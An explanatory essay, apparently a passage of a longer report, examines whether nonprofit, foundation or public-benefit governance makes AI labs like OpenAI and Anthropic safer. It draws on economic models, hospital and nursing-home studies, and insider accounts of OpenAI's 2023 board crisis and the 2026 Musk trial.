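The founder in the model also owns the whole firm. Dario Amodei held only about 2 percent of Anthropic before its share sale, so he receives about two cents of each extra dollar of profit. That should weaken his financial incentive, but the sums are still large. At the market value Anthropic reached on its first day of trading, a decision that moved the share price by 1 percent would change the value of a 2 percent stake by about $350 million. Few people would lose that much from the damage a single product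 decision did to their reputation.

A larger difficulty is that customers in the model pay for the quality they expect, but AI can also harm people who aren't customers. If criminals use a chatbot to break into a bank, the bank may never have been the lab's customer. Nobody pays the lab more to protect bystanders, so a selfish founder has no commercial reason to accept limits for their sake. The model therefore predicts that labs will accept limits where customers are worried about something, such as privacy or reliability, but will protect other people only if the labs' decision-makers care about them or fear being blamed.

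### Doubts about the nonprofit promise

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early critique of Hansmann's theory, argues that contract failure explains why donors prefer nonprofits but not why customers would. A donor to famine relief never sees the food arrive, while a customer at least receives something. On this view, the theory fits OpenAI in 2015, when it relied on donors' pledges, better than it fits a company selling subscriptions.

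*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and denies that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy. Nonprofit managers cannot keep the money saved by lowering quality, but they can still benefit from the reduced effort. The article also argues that untrustworthy sellers can adopt the nonprofit form as easily as honest ones, so buyers learn little from a seller's nonprofit status.

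How much this objection applies to AI labs depends on why a lab would cut corners. Laziness seems an unlikely reason to release a model too soon, since the staff then start work on the next one. The usual temptations are money and speed, and a limit on profit reduces only the first. The point about imitation is harder to answer, because any AI company can become a PBC, and the requirement to balance interests would hardly burden a company that intended to ignore the public.

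Reputation may discourage sellers from cutting quality, as a limit on profit does. *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form* (Vlassopoulos, 2009) extended the Glaeser–Shleifer model to sellers who deal with the same customers repeatedly. In that model, for-profit status is the better choice when a seller can sustain a good reputation. Businesses that buy AI services are repeat customers, and many can switch suppliers, so a conventional company has good reason to keep its models reliable. Reputation works less well against rare disasters, because a lab can neglect a one-in-a-thousand danger for years without any customer noticing.

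### Managers with more than one goal

The economist Michael Jensen made the best-known case against asking managers to serve several interests at once. A manager who must serve shareholders, workers, customers and the public, with no rule for trading one off against another, can justify almost any decision, so nobody can say that the manager has failed. Jensen feared that managers would use this freedom to serve their own interests.

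Delaware's law on public benefit corporations is open to this objection, because courts protect almost any informed and disinterested decision directors make about how to balance competing interests. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions partly answers it by excluding shareholders' interests. But "benefits all of humanity" still contains several goals, since it covers both the student who would gain from a free model today and the person whom the same model might harm.

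Hwang and Lund (2025) dispute the idea that only accountability to shareholders keeps managers efficient. They studied nonprofits that run businesses and found that these had succeeded economically over long periods, where Jensen's argument would predict waste. This is good evidence that such organizations can survive without shareholders, but weaker evidence that their managers pursue the mission, because an organization can prosper while serving its staff instead.

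In an essay on nonprofit governance, Glaeser expected many nonprofits to turn into something like workers' cooperatives, run for the benefit of their most valued employees, because their boards rarely answer to anyone outside. He saw signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and churches, but thought they still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. AI labs depend heavily on a small number of researchers, so the same thing could plausibly happen to them. Wasting money on those researchers would hurt a lab against its competitors, but neglecting the public would not, and might help it.

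Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry instead that guardians will give up too much profit. According to the abstract of their paper, posted on LexBlog, OpenAI and Anthropic take money from profit-seeking investors and let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. They found only one earlier example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and say the guardians there hurt both investors and the mission.

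One ice cream company is weak evidence about AI, but the Glaeser–Shleifer model has the same problem in the extreme case. A trustee with a d of exactly 0 ignores cost and would keep demanding safety work until the lab ran out of money.

### Racing against other labs

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between several companies to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would reshape the whole economy. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Unlike the founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, these companies have to worry that a rival will finish first. Each company has a capability, which is the speed it could reach with no precautions, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. More safety slows the company down, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

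A company scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A company with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, while a company with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, as long as the win is safe.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and the leader chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just under s − 0.2, and its expected score is then roughly s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected score is (1 − e) × s, where e is its enmity. Overtaking is better whenever e × s is greater than 0.2. If the enmity is 1, the leader must keep its safety level down to 0.2 to stay in front, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. If the enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely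 safe.

A sincere mission should lower a lab's enmity, since a rival that builds AI safely also benefits humanity. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI amounts to a promise of low enmity. But the safety of the race depends on the enmity of the company in second place. If that company is mission-driven, the leader has room to slow down, which makes the race safer. If it is hostile, even a mission-driven leader with a good charter lacks that room.

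AI companies also compete for customers month after month, not just for one final prize. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this as a series of rounds in which companies split a market according to their speed. If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60 percent of the market, but it sells nothing that round if customers discover the missing precautions. If precautions cost each company a tenth of the market's value, two careful companies keep 40 percent each after costs, and skipping precautions is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. Outside inspection could make skipping precautions less profitable at any lab, whatever its legal form, by raising the chance of discovery.

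A company that takes risks may also lose everything in a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two careful players earn 59 points each. If only one cuts corners, that player gets 121.6 points unless a disaster wipes them out, and the careful player gets 5.4. If both cut corners, each gets 68 unless disaster strikes. For players who either always cut corners or are always careful, both cutting corners is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is below about 51.5 percent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, both being careful is also stable. Above 92.1 percent, both being careful is the only stable outcome.

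Those payoffs leave out the harm a disaster does to everyone else, which a mission is supposed to make a company take into account. At a 10 percent risk, a player facing a careful opponent would still gain from cutting corners unless it valued that harm at more than about 504 points, or four times the prize. A company that put humanity first would surely value a catastrophe higher than that. So a mission could reverse the result, but only if the people making the decision give that harm enough weight, since writing the mission into a charter does not change the payoffs.

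Labs could also agree to slow down together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust law may stop them, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests turning the core AI labs into nonprofits, which would change the incentives of all the main competitors at once.

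### Amoral drift

A company's owners may want it to do good. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should serve shareholders' welfare and not just their wealth, because pollution affects shareholders too, and they may prefer cleaner factories to higher dividends. If they are right, a conventional AI company with shareholders who worry about AI's harms should also be careful.

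But Hart and Zingales also explained why public companies tend to lose their social commitments, a process they called amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out the steps. A bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company, planning to make it "dirty" and more profitable. Each shareholder has too few votes to affect the outcome, so even those who prefer the clean company are willing to sell. The board expects this and makes the company dirty first to keep control. Directors who believe they must maximize the share price will do the same even without a bidder.

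Hart and Zingales proposed remedies that include clean charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of these, so a hostile bidder could not take control of either company.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in December 2023. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter builds on his work and argues that the labs have guarded against the wrong people, overlooking "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also own shares. Superstakeholders want profit as other shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by resigning or withdrawing computing power, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023. Restricting their votes doesn't remove that power. Anthropic's Class N stock, for example, denies its business partners a vote but leaves them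 whatever leverage they have as suppliers.

This account of where power lies is persuasive, though the chapter describes its explanation of the 2023 crisis as speculation. Employees may not always push toward profit, however. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, two economists at the London School of Economics, showed in a 2005 model that people who believe in an organization's mission will work hard for it with weaker financial incentives. A lab that abandoned its mission would then have to pay more for the same effort, or lose those people. Employees who hold valuable shares and also joined for the mission have reasons to favor each, and neither theory predicts which reasons will prevail.

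The chapter considers granting employees more shares if a lab meets its safety goals, but such grants usually run for about three years and some dangers may take longer to appear. Whoever measured safety would also control everyone's pay, so the chapter proposes giving that job to an outside body like Anthropic's trust. It also proposes low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the existing owners' stakes. The money raised could pay staff and suppliers in cash. According to the chapter, private startups would probably not find enough investors willing to accept a low return for a good cause. Anthropic can now at least offer such debt to the public.

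Tallarita thinks good governance can help for a while but that government has an "inevitable role in AI safety". Tallarita may be right, but amoral drift is hard to test. The theory predicts which way labs will move but not when, so any careful decision today can be explained by saying that the drift hasn't happened yet. A fairer test would be whether mission-driven labs start making the same choices as conventional rivals as competition gets tougher and their employees' shares become more valuable.

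### How well the assumptions fit

Glaeser and Shleifer's result holds only if cheating hurts the buyer, earns the seller money, and has a non-monetary downside for the seller. All three conditions are plausible for AI labs. The timing fits less well, because the customer in their economic model pays once, in advance, while a chatbot subscriber can cancel next month.

The economic models also assume that quality or safety is a single number that everyone wants to be higher, which doesn't fit AI products. Refusing more questions makes an AI model safer with some users but less useful to others, and delaying its release protects some people but withholds help from others. Two directors with no financial stake and the same devotion to humanity could disagree about whether to release a model. So theory doesn't predict that a mission-driven lab will release later, or refuse more, than a conventional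 company. It predicts only that money should weigh less in the decision if the people deciding stand to gain little.

The predictions depend on the sizes of b, d and e, which nobody knows for any AI lab. Comparing products may not reveal them. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that quality a court cannot verify is also hard for researchers to measure. Nonprofits and companies could therefore score the same on everything a study measures and still differ in qualities that buyers have to take on trust.

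## Evidence from other industries and workplace experiments

Two large mission-driven labs are too few for a statistical comparison, so researchers have to look at industries where many organizations with different types of owner sell the same service. American hospitals are the most useful case, because nonprofits, for-profit companies and governments all run them, often in the same city. Nursing homes, foundation-owned companies and benefit corporations provide further evidence. Experiments with hired workers test whether a mission changes how people behave at work.

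### Which services hospitals offer

Jill Horwitz, a law professor then at the University of Michigan, studied whether a hospital's type of owner affects which services it offers. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (Horwitz, 2005) used annual surveys of general hospitals in American cities from 1988 to 2000, covering more than 30 services. Horwitz first sorted the services by profitability, drawing on research, government payment reports, the trade press and interviews with administrators. She then estimated how likely each type of owner was to offer each service, holding constant the hospital's size, region, whether it taught medical students, and the makeup of the local population.

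Open-heart surgery made money because most patients had Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and insurers paid well for it. Psychiatric emergency care usually lost money because many patients were uninsured or had Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people. Home health care was very profitable until Congress cut Medicare's payments for it in 1997. The table gives the estimated chance that a hospital offered each service.

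| Service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-heart surgery, average for 1988–2000 | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Psychiatric emergency care, average for 1988–2000 | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care, 1988 | 17.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% |
| Home health care, 1996 | 60.9% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Home health care, change from 1997 to 2000 | −37.5 points | −7.7 points | −1.5 points |

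The home health figures are the most persuasive. For-profit hospitals might do more heart surgery because they are in places with more insured heart patients. Location is a much weaker explanation for why they rushed into home health care when it paid well and left when it stopped paying, while nonprofits changed far less in the same years.

The study has weaknesses. Hospitals reported their own services, and almost 20 percent did not answer the survey. For-profits were less likely to answer than other hospitals. Very few hospitals changed owners, so Horwitz had to compare different hospitals instead of the same hospital under two owners. When Horwitz compared only hospitals in the same medical region, the pattern held for heart surgery, psychiatric emergencies and home health care, although one of the tests for heart surgery was no longer statistically significant.

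Horwitz and the economist Austin Nichols repeated the analysis in 2022 with data from 2004 to 2019 and found the same ordering of owners, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*. All three types of owner favored profitable services, and the gaps between them were modest. For-profits were 31.5 percent more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, compared with 27.3 percent for nonprofits and 22.2 percent for government hospitals, according to Healthcare Economist (2022). Nonprofits were closer to for-profits than to government hospitals.

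Nonprofit hospitals also offered different services depending on how much for-profit competition they faced. In cities where for-profits had at least a fifth of hospital admissions, Horwitz found nonprofits 5.4 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery than nonprofits elsewhere. From 1994 to 2000, they were also about 7.1 points less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care. Healthcare Dive reported that the 2022 update found the same tendency, and a study of rural hospitals found it too. In the rural study, Horwitz and a co-author could not tell why. Nonprofits might be copying their competitors, or they might be losing profitable patients to for-profits and making up the revenue elsewhere.

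### What hospitals do with new money

In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), the economist Mark Duggan found much less difference between nonprofits and for-profits. He studied a California program that began in 1990 and paid extra to hospitals treating many poor patients. A hospital qualified only if patients who were on Medicaid or uninsured accounted for at least 25 percent of its costs. An average hospital just below that line could gain about $3 million the next year by attracting a few more such patients.

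Duggan followed 397 hospitals from 1987 to 1995. The state changed its payments suddenly, so Duggan could compare each hospital's behavior before and after the change. The theory of the nondistribution constraint suggests that nonprofit managers care less about profit because they cannot keep it. If so, nonprofits should have pursued the new money less than for-profit hospitals did.

When a program gave hospitals a new financial reason to treat Medicaid patients, private nonprofit hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit ones. Both drew Medicaid patients away from government hospitals, whose share of these patients fell from over 42 percent to 29 percent in five years. The program gave hospitals almost no new reason to treat uninsured people, and the government hospitals' share of uninsured patients rose from 38 to 48 percent.

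Duggan then looked at how hospitals used the money. For every $100 a hospital received, its net worth rose by $85 if it was a nonprofit and $100 if it was a for-profit, a difference that could have been chance. Both types put most of the money into financial assets, with no measurable increase in spending on care or equipment. Infant deaths did not fall faster in areas where many Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals. Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit ones.

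The spending result counts against nonprofits more than the patient result does. A manager who cared deeply about poor people would also have been glad to admit more of them once the state paid for it, so the rush for Medicaid patients is weak evidence about motives. But such a manager should have spent at least part of the windfall on better care. The nonprofits may have been saving for lean years, and five years in one state may be too short to tell.

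Duggan's and Horwitz's findings are hard to reconcile completely, because nonprofits responded as strongly as for-profits to California's payments but much less strongly to Medicare's. This may be because treating poor patients was already part of the nonprofits' purpose, while home health care was a sideline. Competition may also matter, since Horwitz notes that in Duggan's data, nonprofits with for-profit competitors responded more than other nonprofits.

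Duggan and several collaborators later studied public hospitals that private owners took over, comparing the same hospitals under different owners. Admissions fell by 8.5 percent and full-time staff by about 8 percent, according to *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). The new owners could be nonprofits or companies, so this is evidence that leaving government ownership matters, but not that nonprofit owners are better than for-profit ones.

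### Nursing homes under stronger profit pressure

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and try to raise their value and sell them within a few years. About 70 percent of American nursing homes were already for-profit, so a private equity purchase usually increases the pressure to make money quickly without changing the home's legal form.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) tracked about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of them. The data covered 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, usually after a hospital procedure. The main measure was whether a patient died during the stay or in the following 90 days.

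A simple comparison found that the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 percent of its usual level, after a private equity firm bought a nursing home. But the new owners also took in healthier patients, which could have hidden a decline in care. To correct for this, the researchers used the distance between patients and nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm should have nothing to do with how sick they are. With this correction, the estimated rise in deaths was 11 percent, which would be one or two extra deaths per 100 patients.

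Changes inside the homes fit this result. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient, and interest payments more than tripled. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the more medical tasks, and care for the sickest patients does not seem to have worsened. The harm fell mainly on lower-risk patients, who depend more on the assistants.

Private equity firms chose which homes to buy and favored larger ones in cities, so the result may not apply to the homes they passed over. Gupta and colleagues also cite two studies with less negative findings. One covered five chains in Ohio and found little evidence of worse quality. The other found that buyouts improved nurse staffing at homes facing strong competition but reduced it at other homes.

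This study compares for-profit owners only with one another, so it provides no evidence about nonprofits. It does suggest that investors' expectations can change a product a great deal even when the directors' legal duties stay the same. A conventional AI company with patient owners could therefore differ as much from one with large debts as either does from a mission-driven lab.

### Companies that foundations own

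Like the OpenAI Foundation, many nonprofit foundations in northern Europe control a business. Typically an entrepreneur gives the company's shares to the foundation and can never take them back. Denmark's three largest companies, the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg, all had foundation owners when Thomsen (2018) reviewed the research in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*.

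Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies keep up with other companies, although standard economics gives several reasons why they should do badly. Nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the business does well, no bidder can take it over and replace poor managers, and the foundation may refuse to sell new shares for fear of losing control. Among 171 companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange in the late 1990s, the 20 with a foundation in majority control did about as well as the rest. A study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 found lower returns on assets and slower sales growth overall, but the large ones earned higher returns than other large companies.

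Foundation-owned companies are also unusually patient. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) shows, using Danish data, that they replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. A comparison of companies in 28 countries found that foundation-owned ones did better on sustainability than conventional ones, according to *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an IE University article by one of the study's researchers.

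None of this proves that foundations cause the difference. Companies rarely move into or out of foundation ownership, as Thomsen points out, so researchers can seldom compare the same company with and without it. Founders may also be more likely to create a foundation for a company that is already stable and profitable.

The Danish foundations also have an easier job than OpenAI's. Most have two goals, to preserve the company and to give its dividends to causes such as research or art, and a director who helps the business prosper serves both. The OpenAI Foundation's directors may have to stop the business from doing something profitable. The Danish studies do not measure whether foundations ever do that, so they provide hardly any evidence that a foundation will restrain a company, though they are good evidence that it can be a patient owner of a successful one.

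Thomsen describes managerial distance, a measure of how independently a foundation and its company are run. Distance is greatest when the two boards share no members. At OpenAI the boards overlap almost completely, so distance is low. Some Danish foundations also share their whole board with the company, but in Denmark a government agency supervises every such foundation, must approve changes to its charter, and can replace its board, though it seldom does. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a similar role for OpenAI.

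Thomsen also reports that foundations whose boards choose their own successors do at least as well financially as those with directors chosen by outsiders. That is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's trustees, who also elect their successors, but a self-selecting board could be good at making money and still neglect its mission.

### Benefit corporations and their investors

Research on public benefit corporations (PBCs) is thinner, because the form is new and most of the companies are small. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) found that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, were willing to fund PBCs. Dorff and colleagues concluded that investors increasingly accepted PBCs as able to earn a reasonable return, but argued that the legal form may have been a secondary factor in investors' decisions. They expected investment to stay concentrated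 in small, new firms for some time, though Anthropic's record share sale is a very large exception.

If investors barely consider PBC status, they presumably do not expect it to cost them much. They could be right, because the duty to balance interests is so loose, or they could be underestimating how directors might one day use it. The study cannot settle this because it covers who funded the companies, not what they went on to make or sell.

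Legal scholars mostly doubt that the benefit corporation form binds anyone. Michael Dorff, who co-wrote the study, calls benefit corporation laws "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is more pessimistic, arguing that the laws at best help companies that already want to behave responsibly. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, finds that limitations in the law's default rules weaken a listed PBC's commitment to its stated benefit.

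One weakness of the PBC form is that a company can give it up. Delaware has amended its law to make this easier for shareholders, and Fisch and Solomon question whether the form's benefits can last in a company with public shareholders. At OpenAI, the Foundation can veto changes to the mission, which partly guards against the company abandoning the form.

Companies have both adopted and dropped public-benefit commitments. Veeva Systems, which makes software for the drug industry, was already listed when its shareholders approved its conversion to a PBC in 2021. Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, gave up its certification in 2017 from B Lab, the nonprofit that drafted the model benefit corporation law. To keep the certification, Etsy would have had to change its legal form. Etsy had never been a PBC, so its directors' duties stayed the same. These examples show how voluntary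 such commitments are, but nobody can observe what either company would have sold if it had decided differently.

### Directors who were free to protect others

Long before PBCs existed, many American states passed constituency statutes, which allow directors of ordinary companies to consider workers, customers, suppliers and local communities when deciding whether to sell the company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2022) examined more than 100 sales to private equity buyers in states with such laws to find out how directors had used this freedom. Tallarita later applied the theory of amoral drift to AI companies.

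The directors and executives negotiated gains for shareholders and for themselves. They generally asked for nothing for anyone else, even though private equity purchases often put workers and others at risk. A small minority of the deals included some protection for them, but it was usually cosmetic.

One objection is that workers and suppliers may not have needed help, because their existing contracts already entitled them to compensation. A 2020 summary of *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* replies that states passed these laws because they thought such contracts gave too little protection. A better objection is that the study covers only sales of companies. Directors who are about to hand over a company, and may receive a large payment for doing so, could behave worse than directors who will stay and face the consequences of their decisions.

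This study is probably the closest evidence available on Anthropic's board. PBC directors are required to balance interests, while the directors in the study were only permitted to, but Delaware's first ruling on the duty made it so easy to satisfy that this difference may have little practical effect. The main difference is who elects the directors. Shareholders elected the directors in the study, while a trust with no financial stake elects at least three of Anthropic's seven. If Anthropic's board behaves better than those directors did, the trust is a more likely reason than the PBC form.

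OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions goes further than a constituency statute, and no study of another industry has tested a rule like it.

### Whether a mission changes how people work

A mission might also affect products through the staff, if people who believe in it work hard even with weaker financial incentives, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts. Asking employees is an unreliable test of this, because people who care about a cause tend to seek out employers who share it. Economists have therefore hired temporary workers and told some of them, chosen at random, about a mission.

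For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), the strategy researcher Vanessa Burbano recruited workers in two online marketplaces and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. In the first marketplace, the message lowered the pay workers asked for only slightly, though the best performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the second, workers who got the message bid 44 percent less for the same job. A follow-up, *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (2019), found that a message about charitable giving made workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others.

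John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and, in some groups, added a socially responsible element to the job. The 2021 version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports that this led 24 percent more workers to shirk their main duties. An earlier version reported a 20 percent increase among more than 3,000 workers. List and Momeni attribute the effect to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere.

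The two results are compatible because Burbano measured what workers would accept and offer to do, while List and Momeni measured whether they cheated. If moral licensing occurs at an AI lab, employees who think they work for the responsible company might examine their decisions less carefully. This is speculation, since nobody has run such an experiment at a lab.

The effect of a mission also depends on the worker. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2016) identified which missions people supported, then randomly assigned them to organizations that did or did not match. Matched workers put in much more effort than mismatched ones. Performance pay also raised effort, but mostly among mismatched workers. *Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause* found that a social mission improved the work only of people who already had prosocial attitudes. Among the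 246 workers in that experiment, those who had chosen the cause outperformed those assigned to it by about half a standard deviation, which would put a typical chooser ahead of roughly 70 percent of the assigned workers.

These results support the idea that a lab with a clear mission can attract committed people and get more from them. They also show how an employer could take advantage of that commitment. In three laboratory experiments, *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* found that people worked harder when their work raised money for charity, and that employers who did not care about the mission exploited this motivation. Workers who notice the exploitation may withdraw the extra effort. *What drives motivated agents* reports that people care mostly about whether their employer shares the mission.

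The jobs in these experiments were all short and paid small sums. Researchers at AI labs may hold shares worth millions of dollars, and no experiment has offered workers anything like that to ignore a mission. The experiments also measured effort rather than what people made. Devoted staff could make a lab's models safer, but they could just as well help the lab build more powerful models faster.

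### Applying the findings to AI labs

Horwitz's method may be more useful for studying AI than any of the hospital results. For-profit and nonprofit hospitals were about equally likely to have MRI scanners, at 51 and 48 percent, so someone who studied only scanners would have concluded that ownership hardly matters. The differences appeared mainly in services that were unprofitable or whose profitability changed. Likewise, comparing how well different chatbots write code would probably reveal nothing about their makers' missions. Researchers would learn more by looking at products that lose money but help the public, or at which labs move quickly to offer something harmful when it becomes profitable.

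Competition from for-profit companies seems likely to affect AI labs as it did nonprofit hospitals, which acted more like for-profit hospitals when they had to compete with them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, Meta and SpaceX for the same customers. If AI follows the same pattern, mission-driven labs will become more like their conventional rivals as competition increases, regardless of their charters. Hospitals are local, so a nonprofit with no for-profit competitor nearby has some protection, whereas an AI lab has to compete with every other lab at once.

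AI also moves much faster. For-profit hospitals took eight years to go from least to most likely to offer home health care, while AI labs release new models every few months. Slow growth did not ruin Denmark's foundation-owned brewer, but an AI lab that grew slowly might soon have no influence over how the technology develops. Thomsen expects patient ownership to help most in large, research-heavy companies with long-lived products. AI labs are large and do a lot of research, but their products are soon replaced.

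The labs' need for capital further weakens the comparison with nonprofit hospitals. These hospitals can accept tax-deductible donations and issue tax-exempt bonds, and Horwitz found no consistent sign that access to capital determined what they offered. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors, which makes them more like the nursing homes where new owners cut nursing assistants' hours. Safety testing is an obvious place for an AI lab to make similar cuts, because customers see little of it.

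The largest difference between nursing homes and AI labs is how easily researchers can measure harm. Gupta and colleagues had data on millions of patients and a clear outcome, death. The worst accidents that AI labs warn about are too rare to count. Everyday harms are easier to count but hard to compare across labs, because labs have different customers, just as the nursing homes had different patients. A lab that sells mainly to programmers will receive fewer reports of harm to teenagers than one with a popular free chatbot, even if its model is no safer.

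## What insiders have said about OpenAI

People outside a lab can see what it releases, but they rarely see the warnings its managers overruled. OpenAI's directors, founders and staff have described some of these decisions in interviews, open letters and court. Nearly all of them had something at stake, such as shares, a lawsuit or a job at a rival. Their testimony is more credible when giving it hurt their own interests, or when people on opposite sides agree about a fact.

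### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of its capped-profit company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat or vote on the nonprofit's board. The board could dismiss the chief executive whenever it thought the mission required it. Its six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders without shares: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

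On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. According to Stokel-Walker, the directors explained publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Employees had a financial reason to want him back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. By Monday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

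That day, staff circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed, and they wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the directors gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, Bret Taylor became chairman, and only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, D'Angelo, kept a seat. The share sale later went ahead.

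The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate Altman's dismissal, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

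The new directors commissioned this review, and they had reason to want the matter closed. But the old board's announcement was also about candor, so both sides agree that trust was the central problem, though they disagree about whether it was separate from safety. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's word cannot judge whether a product is safe, even if no particular product alarms them. However, Toner was defending her own decision, and Taylor replied by pointing to the review.

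### Formal control when staff can leave

OpenAI's directors reversed their decision to fire Sam Altman because the people who made the company valuable could all leave together. No court or shareholder overturned the decision. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to its technology, so employees could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft. If they had left, the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff.

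The staff letter is weaker evidence of why employees sided with Altman. Many would have lost money if the share sale had collapsed. Others may have signed out of loyalty, or because they thought the directors were wrecking the company without explaining why. Once most of their colleagues had signed, joining them carried little risk and refusing was awkward.

Some evidence suggests that the directors handled a justified decision badly. WilmerHale found that they had rushed it, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had given the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of consistently lying. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked it with other people it described.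 When he testified, he ran a rival AI company and still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so it is hard to say whether his interests would have biased him for or against OpenAI. His admission that he had not checked the claims is credible because it makes him look careless.

The directors therefore had a detailed but poorly checked case, and they showed employees almost none of it. If they had first taken the evidence to senior staff and Microsoft, they might have won some support there. On this view, the nonprofit had real control and its directors wasted it. It's impossible to tell from one attempt whether better preparation would have been enough.

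The episode is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could stop a product. Staff would have less reason to revolt if the committee held back one model for a month, because that would threaten their wealth far less than losing the chief executive and a share sale in the same weekend. Nobody has shown that the 2023 board was trying to stop a particular release.

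### Musk's lawsuit and the 2026 trial

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, claiming among other things that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that its leaders had profited unfairly from his gift (unjust enrichment). The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

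Brockman wrote notes for himself in 2017, while OpenAI's founders were debating whether to create a for-profit company. He asked what would take him to $1 billion, and wrote that it would be a lie to profess commitment to the nonprofit and then become a benefit corporation three months later. People have little reason to pose in private notes, so these are good evidence that Brockman thought about personal wealth and knew the change might look dishonest. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control. The notes predate ChatGPT by five years, so they are weak evidence about any later product decision.

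Testimony about products themselves, such as Zico Kolter's on the SSC's two requests for delays, was scarcer.

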